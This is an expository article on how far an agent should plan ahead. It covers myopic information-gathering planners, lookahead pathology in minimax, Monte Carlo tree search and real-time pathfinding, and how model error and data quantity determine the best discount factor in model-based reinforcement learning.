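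In the basic problem, the agent has to determine a hidden yes-or-no fact to a required level of confidence at the lowest cost. It can always run a weak test, but a perfect test becomes available only after a chain of preparatory steps, each of which costs something and reveals nothing. The planner ranks actions by the information they would bring within its horizon, per unit of cost, and it always ranks some information above none. If the chain is too long for the perfect test to fall within the horizon, the first preparatory step appears to bring no information, so the planner runs the weak test instead. Because it then faces the same choice again, it never starts the chain.

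This can be very expensive. Suppose the weak test costs 1 and is right 51% of the time, while the perfect test also costs 1 but first requires three preparatory steps that cost 3 each, for a total of 10. By Hassoon and Dredze's formula, reaching 95% confidence with the weak test takes about 3,300 tests on average. If the weak test were right only 50.5% of the time, it would take about four times as many. Because the weak test's accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 50%, there is no upper limit on the ratio of such a planner's cost to the optimal cost.

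In a variant, a hidden fault may reverse all the weak test's results, so the agent can never reach the required confidence by repeating the test. A planner that never breaks ties in favor of a preparatory step therefore never reaches the goal.

Hassoon and Dredze illustrated the result with simulated circuits, where the agent needed a chain of c tools to measure a deep component. They tried chains of one to four tools and horizons H of one to five steps. The planner reached the goal only when c was smaller than H, because the horizon had to include the final measurement as well as the tools. This is more an illustration than an independent test, since they programmed the planner to start building only if that measurement lay within its horizon. It shows that a long enough horizon is sufficient for any particular chain, but no fixed horizon is sufficient for every chain.

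Lengthening the horizon greatly increases computation. With 11 actions available, an exhaustive search expanded 135 nodes per decision at a horizon of two steps, 1,571 at three and 18,661 at four. A better leaf evaluation avoids most of this work. Hassoon and Dredze's planner, CG-Plan, adds the estimated cost of the tools still missing to the estimated cost of the remaining measurements. In a problem with a two-tool chain and a budget of 30, it reached the goal in all 100 simulated worlds, at an average cost of 9.2, while a planner that maximised one-step information gain failed in all 100. Both planners looked only one step ahead in these experiments, and CG-Plan's advantage came from its leaf evaluation. When Hassoon and Dredze removed the term for missing tools, CG-Plan failed in all 20 worlds they tried.

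CG-Plan needs to know in advance which tools unlock which measurements, which a real scientist often doesn't know. Given the same knowledge, a general-purpose tree search that samples possible futures also solved these problems, using 300 simulations per decision for a chain of two tools and 3,000 for a chain of five. The one-step planner also did well when the weak measurements were informative enough, and in those cases it spent less than an agent that built the tools. Hassoon and Dredze designed their problems to defeat short-sighted planners and make no claim about how common such chains are in real science.

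### When greedy choice is nearly optimal

*Greedy* choice means taking the action with the largest immediate gain at every step. It works well under a condition that Golovin and Krause studied in 2011, called *adaptive submodularity*, in which the expected gain from an observation never increases as the agent learns more. An observation that is nearly worthless now can't become valuable later, so observations that are worthless individually can't be valuable together. As Hassoon and Dredze summarise the result, greedy choice then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, provided that every observation is available from the start.

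The five-coin game violates the condition. A coin from the selected pair gives no information about the correct answer at first, but it gives one bit once the agent knows the context and the other coin. The chain of tools also violates it, because the agent gains no confidence until the decisive measurement becomes available.

Sengupta points out that adaptive submodularity is a property of the objective an agent maximises, and that one task can have several objectives. The five coins have 32 possible arrangements, 16 where the right answer is "match" and 16 where it is "differ", which makes 256 pairs of arrangements with different answers. An agent could choose coins greedily to separate as many of these pairs as possible, and this objective does satisfy adaptive submodularity.

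However, the resulting guarantee is too weak to help, because it ensures a 90% chance of identifying the answer only after about 28 questions, and the agent can uncover only three of the game's five coins. The objective doesn't favour starting with the context either, since 64 pairs remain to be separated whichever coin the agent uncovers first.

### Scoring the hidden cause

A different one-step score can make the context stand out. Sengupta's *latent information gain* measures how much an answer reveals about the hidden cause behind the answers, rather than about what the agent must predict.

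Suppose the agent in the five-coin game describes the hidden cause by the context, the two coins in the selected pair and the correct answer. The context then provides one bit of information about the cause. Any other coin provides half a bit on average, because it belongs to the selected pair only half the time. The agent therefore uncovers the context first. After that, each coin in the selected pair provides one bit and each coin in the other pair provides none. The agent takes the plan worth 0.91 even though it scores only one step ahead. Sengupta's planner used this kind of description and a rule for when to stop, and it matched full-depth search on context parity with a fifth to a nineteenth of the work.

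The method's results depend on how the agent describes the cause. If the description is all five coins, every coin provides exactly one bit, so the context scores the same as the rest. Including an irrelevant detail can do more damage. Suppose the agent must say whether two coins match and can ask two questions, and one of the available questions is about an unrelated fact with four equally likely values. If the description includes that fact, asking about it provides two bits while each coin provides only one, so the useless question ranks first. At 0.03 per question, the planner's expected score falls from 0.94 to 0. Two-step search earns 0.94 under either description, because the description doesn't change the probabilities of the answers.

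Sengupta proves that if anything is worth asking, at least one single question will have a positive score. This holds when the cause determines the correct answer and the answers are independent once the cause is known. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the best question will have the highest score.

The experiments showed the same dependence. In the benchmark task CUBE-NM, a context feature indicates which block of ten features contains the clues. In a noisy version, looking three questions ahead earned 0.037 more than looking two ahead. A planner that tried each first question and then followed the latent score used about a twelfth of the search and came within 0.003 of the three-question search, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The planner's fitted model represented the cause by class and context. On context parity, where the fitted model represented the cause by all the features,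 the same method earned 0.38 on average, while full-depth search earned 0.78.

An agent can sometimes learn a good model from data. On a noise-free version of CUBE-NM, Sengupta fitted general models that didn't know which feature was the context. When he chose the model's size by how well it predicted held-out examples, the model recovered nearly all of the structure, and the latent score reached 89% accuracy. When he used a criterion that penalises complexity more heavily, the model lost the link between the context and the blocks. Every planner then scored between 41% and 47%, including the one that searched three questions ahead, because searching deeper can't find a combination that the model leaves out.

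### How often depth pays on ordinary problems

The problems so far were designed to reward depth. Sengupta also compared planners on nine real datasets, including measurements of wines, images of handwritten digits and medical records. He turned each dataset into tasks with at most ten yes-or-no features, where the agent could ask three questions, with a penalty of 0.01 each, before predicting the class. The scores below are averages on held-out cases, calculated as in the coin game.

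| Dataset | One question ahead | Two ahead | Three ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.066 |
| Wine | 0.799 | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 0.475 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| PhysioNet (medical records) | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| Iris | 0.514 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| Average of all nine | 0.567 | 0.569 | 0.579 |

The planner that looked three questions ahead earned 0.0100 more on average than the one that looked two ahead, with an interval from −0.0125 to 0.0324, so the true average gain could be zero. Most of the measured gain came from the digits dataset. With ten possible digits, a guess is worth making only when one of them is more than 50% likely, and the planner needs to see about three pixels to reach that point. On MiniBooNE, the second step of lookahead helped and the third added nothing. On iris, the model fitted the data poorly, and both deeper planners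 did worse than the one-step planner.

Nine datasets are too few to show that deeper search is useless on ordinary problems. Reducing each feature to yes or no may also have removed some combinations that deeper search could have found. The planner's model could partly predict where deeper search would help. Across the 27 tasks, the gain it predicted from a third step had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the gain on held-out cases.

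The benefit of looking further ahead was clearer in a version of Twenty Questions. The agent had seven yes-or-no questions to identify an item, and a language model supplied the answers. When the agent looked three questions ahead instead of two, its success rate was 3.7 percentage points higher with Qwen as the model and 4.5 points higher with GLM.

With Qwen, however, a planner that tried each possible first question and then simulated a one-step policy through all seven questions beat the three-question search by 6.2 points. After seeing the results, Sengupta attributed the gap to how the three-question search scored plans. It scored each plan by the chance of naming the item after three answers. Three yes-or-no answers can single out at most eight items, and between 8 and 27 of the 32 available questions could start a plan that reached this ceiling. These questions received the same score,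 so the search took the first of them on the list.

A long horizon can matter in robot path planning. In *IA-TIGRIS*, Moon, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) simulated a drone that could fly 15,000 metres to reduce uncertainty about where objects were on a map. They compared planning over the whole remaining flight with planning at most 5,000 metres ahead. On a map with four separate clusters of uncertainty, the long-horizon planner divided its flight among all four. The short-horizon planner used most of its distance on the first two, ran out of range at the third and never reached the fourth.

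On a second map, the uncertain areas overlapped and the richest lay near the start. The short-horizon planner did slightly better there because it concentrated on the rich area while the long-horizon planner flew further out. A perfect planner for the whole flight would do at least as well on average as a short-sighted one, since it could choose the same route. But IA-TIGRIS builds its routes from random samples and has about ten seconds for each plan, so a longer horizon means searching more possible routes in the same time. Moon and colleagues illustrate the comparison with only one run on each map. They report that planning over the whole flight usually works best in their applications, where uncertainty tends to be clustered.

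## Can looking further ahead lead to worse choices when the model is correct?

In one of the drone tests, the planner with the longer horizon did slightly worse because it had more routes to search in the same ten seconds. Deeper search can also lead to worse choices when a planner finishes the whole search and knows the rules of its world perfectly. The problem usually lies in the leaf evaluations, the planner's estimates of how good the situation is at the points where the search stops. A deeper search combines more of these estimates, and their errors may cancel out or build up. This effect, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, is called a *lookahead pathology*, and researchers first found it in the mathematics of two-player games.

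### How minimax can magnify errors

A chess program knows the rules exactly but can't search to the end of most games. Instead, it can use a procedure called *minimax*, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates who is winning in each position where it stops, and works backwards. It assumes that the program will choose the best move for itself on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program. Dana Nau, in a 1979 dissertation, and Donald Beal, in a 1980 paper, found mathematically that minimax can amplify the errors in these estimates. Experience with game programs had by then convinced almost everyone in the field that deeper minimax search produces better moves.

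In a simple model of a game without draws, the player to move always has two options and wins from any given position with probability p, independently of other positions. The player loses exactly when both options lead to positions that the opponent, who moves next, wins. This has probability p², so for p to be the same at every level of the game, it must satisfy p = 1 − p², which gives p ≈ 0.618.

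Suppose also that the leaf evaluation labels each position "won" or "lost" and gets 10% of the labels wrong at random. The search uses these labels to infer the label of the position one level up.

| True situation one level up | Probability | What causes a wrong label | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither option wins | 0.382 | at least one leaf is wrong | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| One option wins | 0.472 | the winning option's leaf is wrong and the other is right | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
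| Both options win | 0.146 | both leaves are wrong | 0.1² = 1% |

The overall error rate is 0.382 × 19% + 0.472 × 9% + 0.146 × 1%, or about 11.7%. Most of it comes from lost positions. Minimax selects the best option, so one mistaken leaf is enough to make a lost position look won.

The errors keep growing as the labels pass through more levels. Suppose one of the program's two moves wins and the other loses, and the program tosses a coin if both get the same label.

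| Moves searched ahead | Average error rate of the labels one move ahead | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 86.9% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 16.0% | 82.0% |
| 5 | 19.3% | 81.0% |
| 6 | 21.0% | 76.1% |

At much greater depths, the two moves get the same label almost every time, and the chance of choosing the winning one falls towards 50%.

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) summarises a more general result from Nau's dissertation. In his games, whenever a player's choice matters, m of the available moves are right and n are wrong, and the errors in the leaf evaluations are independent. Nau proved that for almost every leaf evaluation, and for all but a finite number of combinations of m and n, the chance of choosing a right move approaches m/(m + n) as the search gets deeper, which is the same as choosing at random. As in the two-option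 game, deeper search makes it more likely that all the moves receive the same value. The theorem applies only to searches that stop before the end of the game, because a search that reaches the end needs no estimates.

### Why chess programs mostly escape

Minimax works well in real games, so *Minimaks in napaka pri ocenjevanju položajev* (Luštrek and Gams, 2003) concludes that the simple mathematical model must leave something out. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) uses simulated games to find out which features matter. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises the answer: pathology, where deeper search leads to worse choices, is strongest when players have many moves to choose from, when the values of nearby positions are only weakly correlated, and when the leaf evaluation can take only a few distinct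 values.

The number of available moves, or *branching factor*, matters because each extra move is another chance for a misjudged leaf to make a lost position look won. If the error rate is 10%, minimax mislabels a lost position 19% of the time with two moves available, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty. A typical chess position has about thirty moves, so chess programs would be badly affected if nothing else mattered.

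Looking further ahead is less likely to lead to worse choices when nearby positions have similar values. If both options in the two-option game always had the same true value, minimax would mislabel a won position only when both leaves were wrong, which happens 1% of the time, instead of 7% of the time. With the same mix of won and lost positions one level up, the overall error rate there would be 7.9%, lower than at the leaves. A single chess move leaves most of the pieces where they were, so neighbouring positions tend to be of similar strength. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite earlier work on artificial games in which each move adds to or subtracts from a running total that determines the result. In those games, this similarity was enough to eliminate pathology.

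*Granularity* is the number of distinct values that the leaf evaluation can take. If the evaluation can only be "won" or "lost", moves often tie and the program has to choose at random. Chess programs score positions on a fine numerical scale, so ties are rarer and a small difference between two moves can remain after the leaf values are backed up the tree.

Two other proposals concern how the simple model treats errors. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) gives positions real-number values instead of just a win or a loss, and reports that modelling the evaluation error appropriately then eliminates the pathology. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* (1985) points out that real games can end at many different depths, and that the pathology disappears if enough positions end the game. In the two-option game, small errors grow by about 24% per level on average. They would shrink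 if more than about 19% of positions at each level ended the game, with the usual proportions of wins and losses.

Nau and colleagues found situations where looking ahead was counterproductive in two chess endgames, in a modified version of the African board game kalah, and in the 8-puzzle, where a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3×3 frame. They concluded that such pathology is more common than researchers had thought, although Nguyen and Ramanujan read the same work as finding that it isn't widespread in real games. Both can be true, because searching deeper can help a program over a whole game but still lead it to worse moves in particular positions.

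*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (2018) argues that every game that either player could win should have some pathological sections. It describes a version of minimax that recognises these sections and searches them less deeply. In kalah, this version outperformed ordinary minimax when the degree of pathology was high.

### When a search averages its estimates

*Monte Carlo tree search*, the method used in the Go program AlphaGo, explores some lines of play more deeply than others. In each round, it walks down the tree it has built so far, evaluates one new position, and adds the result to the running average of every position along the path. In its most popular version, UCT, the walk always takes the option with the highest value of

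average result + c √(log n / m),

where n is the number of visits to the current position, m is the number of visits to the option, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The second term favours options that the search has rarely visited, and a larger c makes it explore more evenly. When its budget runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT settles on the best action if it can run indefinitely. Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether more search could make its choices worse when the search is finite. They tested UCT on artificial games in which every position is won or lost. Every move from a lost position loses. At least one move from a won position keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, called the *critical rate*. If the critical rate is 0, no move from a won position is a mistake, and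 if it is 1, only one move keeps the win.

Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games, each up to 50 moves deep, for every combination of settings. They drew the leaf evaluations from scores the chess program Stockfish gave to winning and losing chess positions. Then they ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 rounds and compared how often it chose a correct first move with its rate after 10 rounds.

At a critical rate of 1, UCT showed pathology, meaning that searching further led to worse choices, regardless of the branching factor, the exploration constant c or the source of the leaf evaluations. At 0.9, the pathology was clearest when the branching factor and c were large. At 0.5, it was almost completely absent.

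The games' structure helps explain this. With a critical rate of 1 and two moves per position, the player is winning immediately after the right move and losing immediately after the wrong one, so the share of winning positions differs by 100 percentage points. This difference halves with each level further down, to 50 points, then 25, and so on. With ten moves per position, it shrinks tenfold at each level, while with two moves and a critical rate of 0.5, it shrinks by only a quarter.

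If UCT explores both moves evenly, its averages eventually come mostly from deep positions, which look almost the same under either move. With perfect evaluations, the averages would be 67 points apart with two complete levels under each move, but only about 1 point apart with ten. Averaging also reduces the noise in the evaluations as the tree grows, but the noise shrinks more slowly than the gap, so the difference between the moves gradually becomes too small to distinguish from the noise.

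Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that pathology can occur even with perfect leaf evaluations. When the critical rate is 1 and the search has a budget of N rounds, pathology is certain if the exploration constant c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)). For 100 rounds this bound is about 330, which is so high in games where the averages lie between 0 and 1 that the search explores almost evenly. In the experiments, pathology often appeared at much lower values of c.

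Ordinary minimax also performed worse as it searched deeper in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 or more, even though the leaf evaluations used a fine scale. A fine scale is therefore not enough to prevent pathology when one move can completely change the value of a position.

To see whether critical rates are this high in real games, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated them in samples of about 20,000 chess positions, using deep Stockfish searches in place of the true results. Around 40–50% of the positions had a critical rate above 0.9. These estimates are probably too high, because Nguyen and Ramanujan counted any advantage as a win and any disadvantage as a loss, so a slight inaccuracy in a nearly level position counts as a losing move. They didn't test whether UCT shows pathology in chess. UCT showed little or none in small versions of the artificial games where the problem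 was first found in minimax.

### Planning a route without an opponent

Bulitko and colleagues discovered lookahead pathology in single-agent search in 2003, using a small artificial tree. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005) discusses an example in which the error rises from 0.461 at depth one to 0.486 at depth two. The leaf evaluation in that example has two properties researchers consider desirable. It never overestimates the remaining cost, and its estimates for two states never differ by more than the cost of getting from one to the other. Bulitko later observed pathology in the 8-puzzle with estimates from a neural network.

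In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko (2008) used five maps from a commercial role-playing game to test whether looking further ahead can lead to worse choices. They generated 1,000 pathfinding problems with a shortest path of length 90 to 100 and compared lookahead depths from 1 to 10. At depth d, the agent searches up to d moves in every direction, then estimates the distance to the goal from each square at the edge of the searched area, assuming no obstacles beyond it. It walks to the most promising of these squares and searches again. If a search shows that the estimate for the agent's current square was too low, the agent raises that estimate, which eventually gets the agent out of dead ends.

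In 92.8% of the problems, at least one of the nine increases in depth made the agent's path longer. This is a lenient test, but in 45% of the problems, three or more of the increases did so. Luštrek and Bulitko had checked whether pathology came only from trivial differences in *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding* (2006), which used problems with distances from 1 to 100. They counted only cases where one more step of depth raised the agent's rate of wrong moves by more than 9%, and still found pathology in 57.7% of those problems.

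This pathology came mainly from how the agent used its search, and little of it came from the maps themselves. When Luštrek and Bulitko put the agent on individual squares and looked only at its first move, searching one step deeper turned a right move into a wrong one on just 3.9% of squares.

The largest effect found came from searching too rarely. An agent with a depth of ten takes ten steps before it searches again, so it searches less per move than its depth suggests and has a smaller advantage over a shallower agent. When the agent searched after every move, the share of problems in which extra depth lengthened the path fell from 92.8% to 39.8%. Paths were also 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter at depths above one. At depth ten, however, the agent examined about 11 times as many squares per move.

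Learning also helped shallow searches more than deep ones, because an agent that searches less deeply revisits squares more often and so benefits more from the estimates it has corrected. When Luštrek and Bulitko measured wrong moves using the original estimates, the share of problems with pathology fell from 93.7% to 70.4%.

Another explanation resembles the problem with minimax. The agent favours squares with low estimates, and because the estimates ignore obstacles, the lowest ones are often the most wrong. A deeper search gives the agent more squares to choose from. On open ground, the edge of the searched area contains 8 squares at depth one and 80 at depth ten. If 1% of squares had a badly low estimate, independently of each other, the chance of at least one being on the edge would rise from 8% to 55%.

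Luštrek and Bulitko tested this by replacing every underestimate with an equally large overestimate, which requires knowing the true distances. The evidence was mixed. The share of problems with pathology in path length fell only to 86.2%, and the share with at least four increases rose from 18% to 55%, but the paths were 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter than with the original estimates. An agent can therefore show more pathology and still perform much better, because pathology measures how results change with depth, not how good they are.

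### Exact search in an exact model

A deeper search that is cut off before it finishes can also do worse than a shallower one that finishes. On the noisy CUBE-NM tasks, Sengupta first tested a three-question planner that used its one-question choice if it couldn't finish evaluating any three-question plan. With a limit of 4,096 simulated answers per decision, it scored 0.028 less than the two-question planner. He then made it complete the two-question search first and keep that choice unless the deeper search finished evaluating a better one. After this change, it never scored below the two-question planner.

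That fix protects the search's predicted value, but it can't guarantee the agent's actual score. Sengupta proves this with a small counterexample, which he checked with the proof checker Lean. The agent knows the exact probabilities and completes every search. It faces one of 12 possible cases with different probabilities, and it can tell them apart only by asking about five yes-or-no features. It must ask four different questions, with no penalty for asking, and then name the most probable answer. It plans again after every reply.

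| Planner | Predicted chance of being right | Actual chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Two questions ahead | 24/29 (83%) | 29/29 (100%) |
| Three questions ahead | 27/29 (93%) | 28/29 (97%) |

The prediction is the agent's chance of being right if it had to answer after two or three questions. Planning further ahead can't lower this prediction, because the agent could follow its best two-question plan, ask a third question and ignore the reply. But the agent answers after four questions, and the best first question in a three-question plan may be a poor first question in a four-question plan.

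The same thing can happen without any uncertainty. Suppose a student must choose between two courses, can't switch later, and will take an exam after three months. She knows exactly what mark she would get at each point in either course.

| Course | Mark after one month | After two months | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 8 |

If she looks one month ahead, she chooses A and predicts a mark of 3. If she looks two months ahead, she chooses B and predicts 7. Each prediction is correct for an exam held at the end of the period she considered, but after three months she gets 10 with A and only 8 with B. Looking a second month ahead therefore raises her predicted mark by 4 but lowers her actual mark by 2.

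The deeper searches in chess-like games and on the maps could go wrong by trusting overly optimistic estimates, but here both planners did better than they predicted. Sengupta proves that such a prediction is a guaranteed minimum for the agent's result when the agent has an exact model, plans again after every reply and can stop at any time. Looking further ahead raises this minimum, but the actual result can still fall because it may already have been well above the minimum.

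The counterexample shows that such a loss is possible, but not that it is common, and the loss is only 1/29. The loss comes entirely from the three-question planner's first question. After that, the planner has three questions left and can search to the end, so it makes the best choices still available. If it had searched four questions ahead from the start, it would have scored 29/29, because that search includes every plan the agent could follow.

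## How far should an agent plan when its model is wrong?

Sengupta's counterexample gave the planner an exact model. Most agents have to estimate a model from limited experience, and a longer planning horizon lets that model's errors build up over more steps. An agent with a poor model can do better by planning fewer steps ahead than its task lasts, even with unlimited computation.

Suppose a machine costs 20 and pays 1 immediately and 1 on every later step until it breaks down. In the agent's model, the chance of a breakdown is 1% per step, but the true chance is 5%. If the machine survives each step with probability q and the discount factor is γ, its payments are worth 1/(1 − γq) in total.

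An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 values the machine at 9.2 and doesn't buy it, while one that plans with γ = 0.99 values it at 50.3 and does. If the correct discount factor is 0.99, the machine is actually worth 16.8, so the far-sighted agent loses 3.2 and the short-sighted one loses nothing. The short-sighted agent was partly lucky, because if the model had been right, it would still have turned the machine down and missed a gain of about 30.

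Both agents use the same wrong breakdown rate, so they overvalue the machine, by 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and by about 33 at γ = 0.99. Making the effective horizon ten times as long therefore makes the error almost 15 times as large.

### Why the planner finds the model's mistakes

A planner that picks the option with the highest noisy estimate, without correcting for the noise, usually overestimates that option's value. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. If three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54, and with 1,000 it averages 3.24.

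This leads to disappointment, but it does further harm only when an overrated option displaces a better one. Suppose the agent also has an option it knows is worth exactly 1. A single worthless alternative looks better than that option 16% of the time. With ten worthless alternatives, at least one looks better 82% of the time.

In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) use the term *planner overfitting* for behaviour that exploits errors in a learned model. The name comes from statistics, where a flexible model fitted to a small sample can match the noise in the sample and then predict new cases badly. Minimax search similarly selects favourable errors in its leaf evaluations, but in planner overfitting the errors are in the agent's model of how the world works.

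A longer horizon makes overfitting worse partly because it increases the number of policies the planner might choose. At γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If it knows the rewards, mistakes about what happens next can't change its choice, so only one policy is possible. Jiang and colleagues count the policies that would be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities, with the rewards held fixed. They prove that raising γ never removes a policy from this set. They also prove that the set eventually contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, unless the highest available reward is the same in every state. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

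The set of policies that can be optimal never shrinks as the discount factor γ rises, because a patient agent in a slow world behaves like an impatient agent in a faster one. Suppose a policy is optimal in some world at γ = 0.9, and we add a 53% chance on every step that the agent stays where it is. An agent with γ = 0.95 ranks all policies in this slower world exactly as the first agent did in the original. Arumugam and colleagues estimated the size of the set in random problems and found that it grew gradually with γ, so adjusting γ gives fine control over it.

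### A bound on the loss

Jiang and colleagues combine the two effects of the horizon in one formula. An agent plans with discount factor γ in a model estimated from data, and the true task has discount factor γ_eval. Its *planning loss* is the value it gives up, from the worst possible starting state, by following this plan instead of the best policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is no more than

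R_max (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2 R_max ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε = √( log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n ).

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The formula assumes that no reward is negative and that the agent knows the rewards and estimates only the transitions.

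The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon. It equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1 − γ_eval) and 1/(1 − γ), as if the agent missed the largest possible reward on every step it left out of its plan. It falls to zero when γ reaches γ_eval.

The rest is the loss from model error, which grows with the square of the planning horizon. It has one factor of 1/(1 − γ) because an error about the next state can distort the estimated value of everything that follows, and a second because the agent can make such an error at every step of the plan. The 2 is needed because the model can underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate that of the chosen one at the same time. The sampling-error factor ε shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples. It also rises slowly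 with the number of candidate policies, because the guarantee has to cover all of them.

The table gives the bound for a maximum reward of 1 and γ_eval = 0.99, treating ε as the same at every horizon.

| Planning discount | Effective horizon | Loss from planning too short | Loss from model error, ε = 0.01 | Total | Loss from model error, ε = 0.001 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 90 | 2 | 92 | 0.2 | 90.2 |
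| 0.95 | 20 | 80 | 8 | **88** | 0.8 | 80.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 20 | **20** |

The total is lowest at a discount of 0.95 with the larger sampling error, and at 0.99, the task's true discount, with the smaller one. If γ can take any value, the bound is lowest at an effective horizon of 1/(4ε) steps, which is 25 steps for ε = 0.01. Once ε is below 0.0025, the full 100 steps are best. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) restates the bound with an extra factor of γ in the model-error part, but this doesn't change which discount is best here.

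These numbers only illustrate the shape of the trade-off. The total reward in this example can't exceed 100, so a bound of 88 on the agent's loss is nearly useless, and a bound of 200 is completely useless. The data requirements are also unrealistic. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, reducing ε to 0.01 with 95% confidence takes roughly 50,000 samples of every action in every state. Arumugam and colleagues calculated that, for random problems of this size, the bound favours the full horizon only above about 900,000 samples. In actual problems of the same kind, they found that the best discount rose with far less data.

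In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue that the bound is loose because it ignores the problem's structure. If the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, for example, planning one step ahead loses nothing, however long the task lasts. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari had already identified structural properties that limit the loss when the model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand extend the approach to estimated models, and their bound is tighter than the 2015 one in most of the random problems they sampled. An agent can't use their bound directly to set its horizon, because calculating it requires the true model.

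### How the best horizon changes with data

Jiang and colleagues first saw long horizons hurt performance in a set of random problems. When the agent had between 5 and 50 recorded trajectories of ten random actions each, the best planning discount averaged only about 0.4 to 0.65, far below the true 0.99. Even with 50 trajectories, the agent had seen each action in each state only about 25 times on average. The best discount rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual problem.

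A similar pattern appears when the rules are exact but the agent can only sample what might happen. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, the averaging tree search, on a task in which a robot collects rock samples on a 7×8 map. They gave it 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated trajectories per decision and varied their maximum length. An intermediate length was best in all three cases, and the best length increased with the number of trajectories. A small set of simulated trajectories is in effect an inaccurate model of the situation, even if each one follows the true rules.

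An agent that doesn't know how good its model is can estimate a suitable horizon by *cross-validation*. It divides its data into three parts and builds one model from two of them and another from the third. It then plans in the first model with each candidate discount and scores each plan in the second. In 10,000 random problems, Jiang and colleagues found that this did nearly as well as the best fixed discount for each amount of data, while no single discount did well for all amounts. The method can go wrong when the third part is small, because a model built from a few observations makes the world look more predictable than it is.

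Experience from other tasks can also justify a longer horizon. Khetarpal and colleagues gave an agent a series of 15 similar tasks, with only five samples of each action in each state per task. The agent modeled each new task by combining these samples with the average of the earlier tasks. The best planning discount rose from below 0.5 at the start to above 0.7 by the end. When the tasks had little in common, the best discount stayed at about 0.5. Khetarpal and colleagues also tested simple rules that raise the discount as the agent gains experience. These rules lost less than planning with the true discount of 0.99 from the start.

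Lefebvre and Durand varied how much the agent could observe instead of how much data it had. They generated 10,000 random problems with ten states, then merged states so that the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or none of them from each other. For each version, they found the discount factor beyond which more foresight no longer changes the best policy. This threshold tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states. It was zero when all the states looked the same, because the agent then has to do the same thing everywhere.

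They also trained 150 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise. With clean sensors, the highest discount factor, 0.98, gave the best results. With moderate noise, some lower ones did better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. These agents learned by trial and error and had no explicit model to overfit, so the result suggests that a short horizon can also help when observations are noisy. The experiment covered only one simple task, with ten agents per setting.

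### Discounting as a blunt correction

Lowering the discount factor is a form of *regularization*, the statistical term for methods that stop a model from following its data too closely. Discounting acts like a chance that the task ends at each step, so planning with a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.99 adds a further 9% chance of ending per step.

*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) proves that the agent would choose the same policy if this 9% chance moved it to a randomly picked state instead of ending the task. The agent's prospects after a random jump are the same whatever it did before, so the jump can't favour one action over another. Lowering the discount factor is therefore equivalent to mixing the learned model with the assumption that the next state is random.

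This correction has a weakness, which is that it treats well-known and barely known actions alike. Suppose the agent has tried one action 1,000 times and another 5 times. By Rathnam and colleagues' formula, lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 in effect adds 100 imaginary observations of random jumps to the first action's record and only half an observation to the second's. A sensible correction would barely change the estimates for the first action and change those for the second much more.

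However, Rathnam and colleagues' experiments on three small problems didn't clearly show that discounting works worse when data are uneven. The best method depended on the problem and on how the data were collected. In a problem with a small reward nearby and a large one far away, discounting worked well when the data came from random actions. When more of the data came from an agent that already acted optimally, none of the three methods helped in that problem.

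*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much model error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where less accumulates. The agent learned significantly more efficiently than the model-based and model-free methods it was compared with.

Planning with some randomness can also limit planner overfitting. Arumugam and colleagues had agents plan as if they would take a random action some of the time, which makes it harder to rely on a precise sequence of events that exists only in the model. Some randomness helped, and the best amount fell as the data increased, much as the best discount factor rises with more data.

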